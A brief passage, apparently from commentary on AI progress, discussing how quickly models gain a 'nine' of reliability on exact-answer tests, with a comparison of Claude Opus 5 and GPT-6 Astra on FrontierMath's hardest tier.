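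Models can gain a nine within months on tests with exact answers. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the hardest part of FrontierMath is almost exactly one nine, though the test is small and the models come from different companies. Developers rarely record how long the second nine takes because they usually retire the benchmark first.
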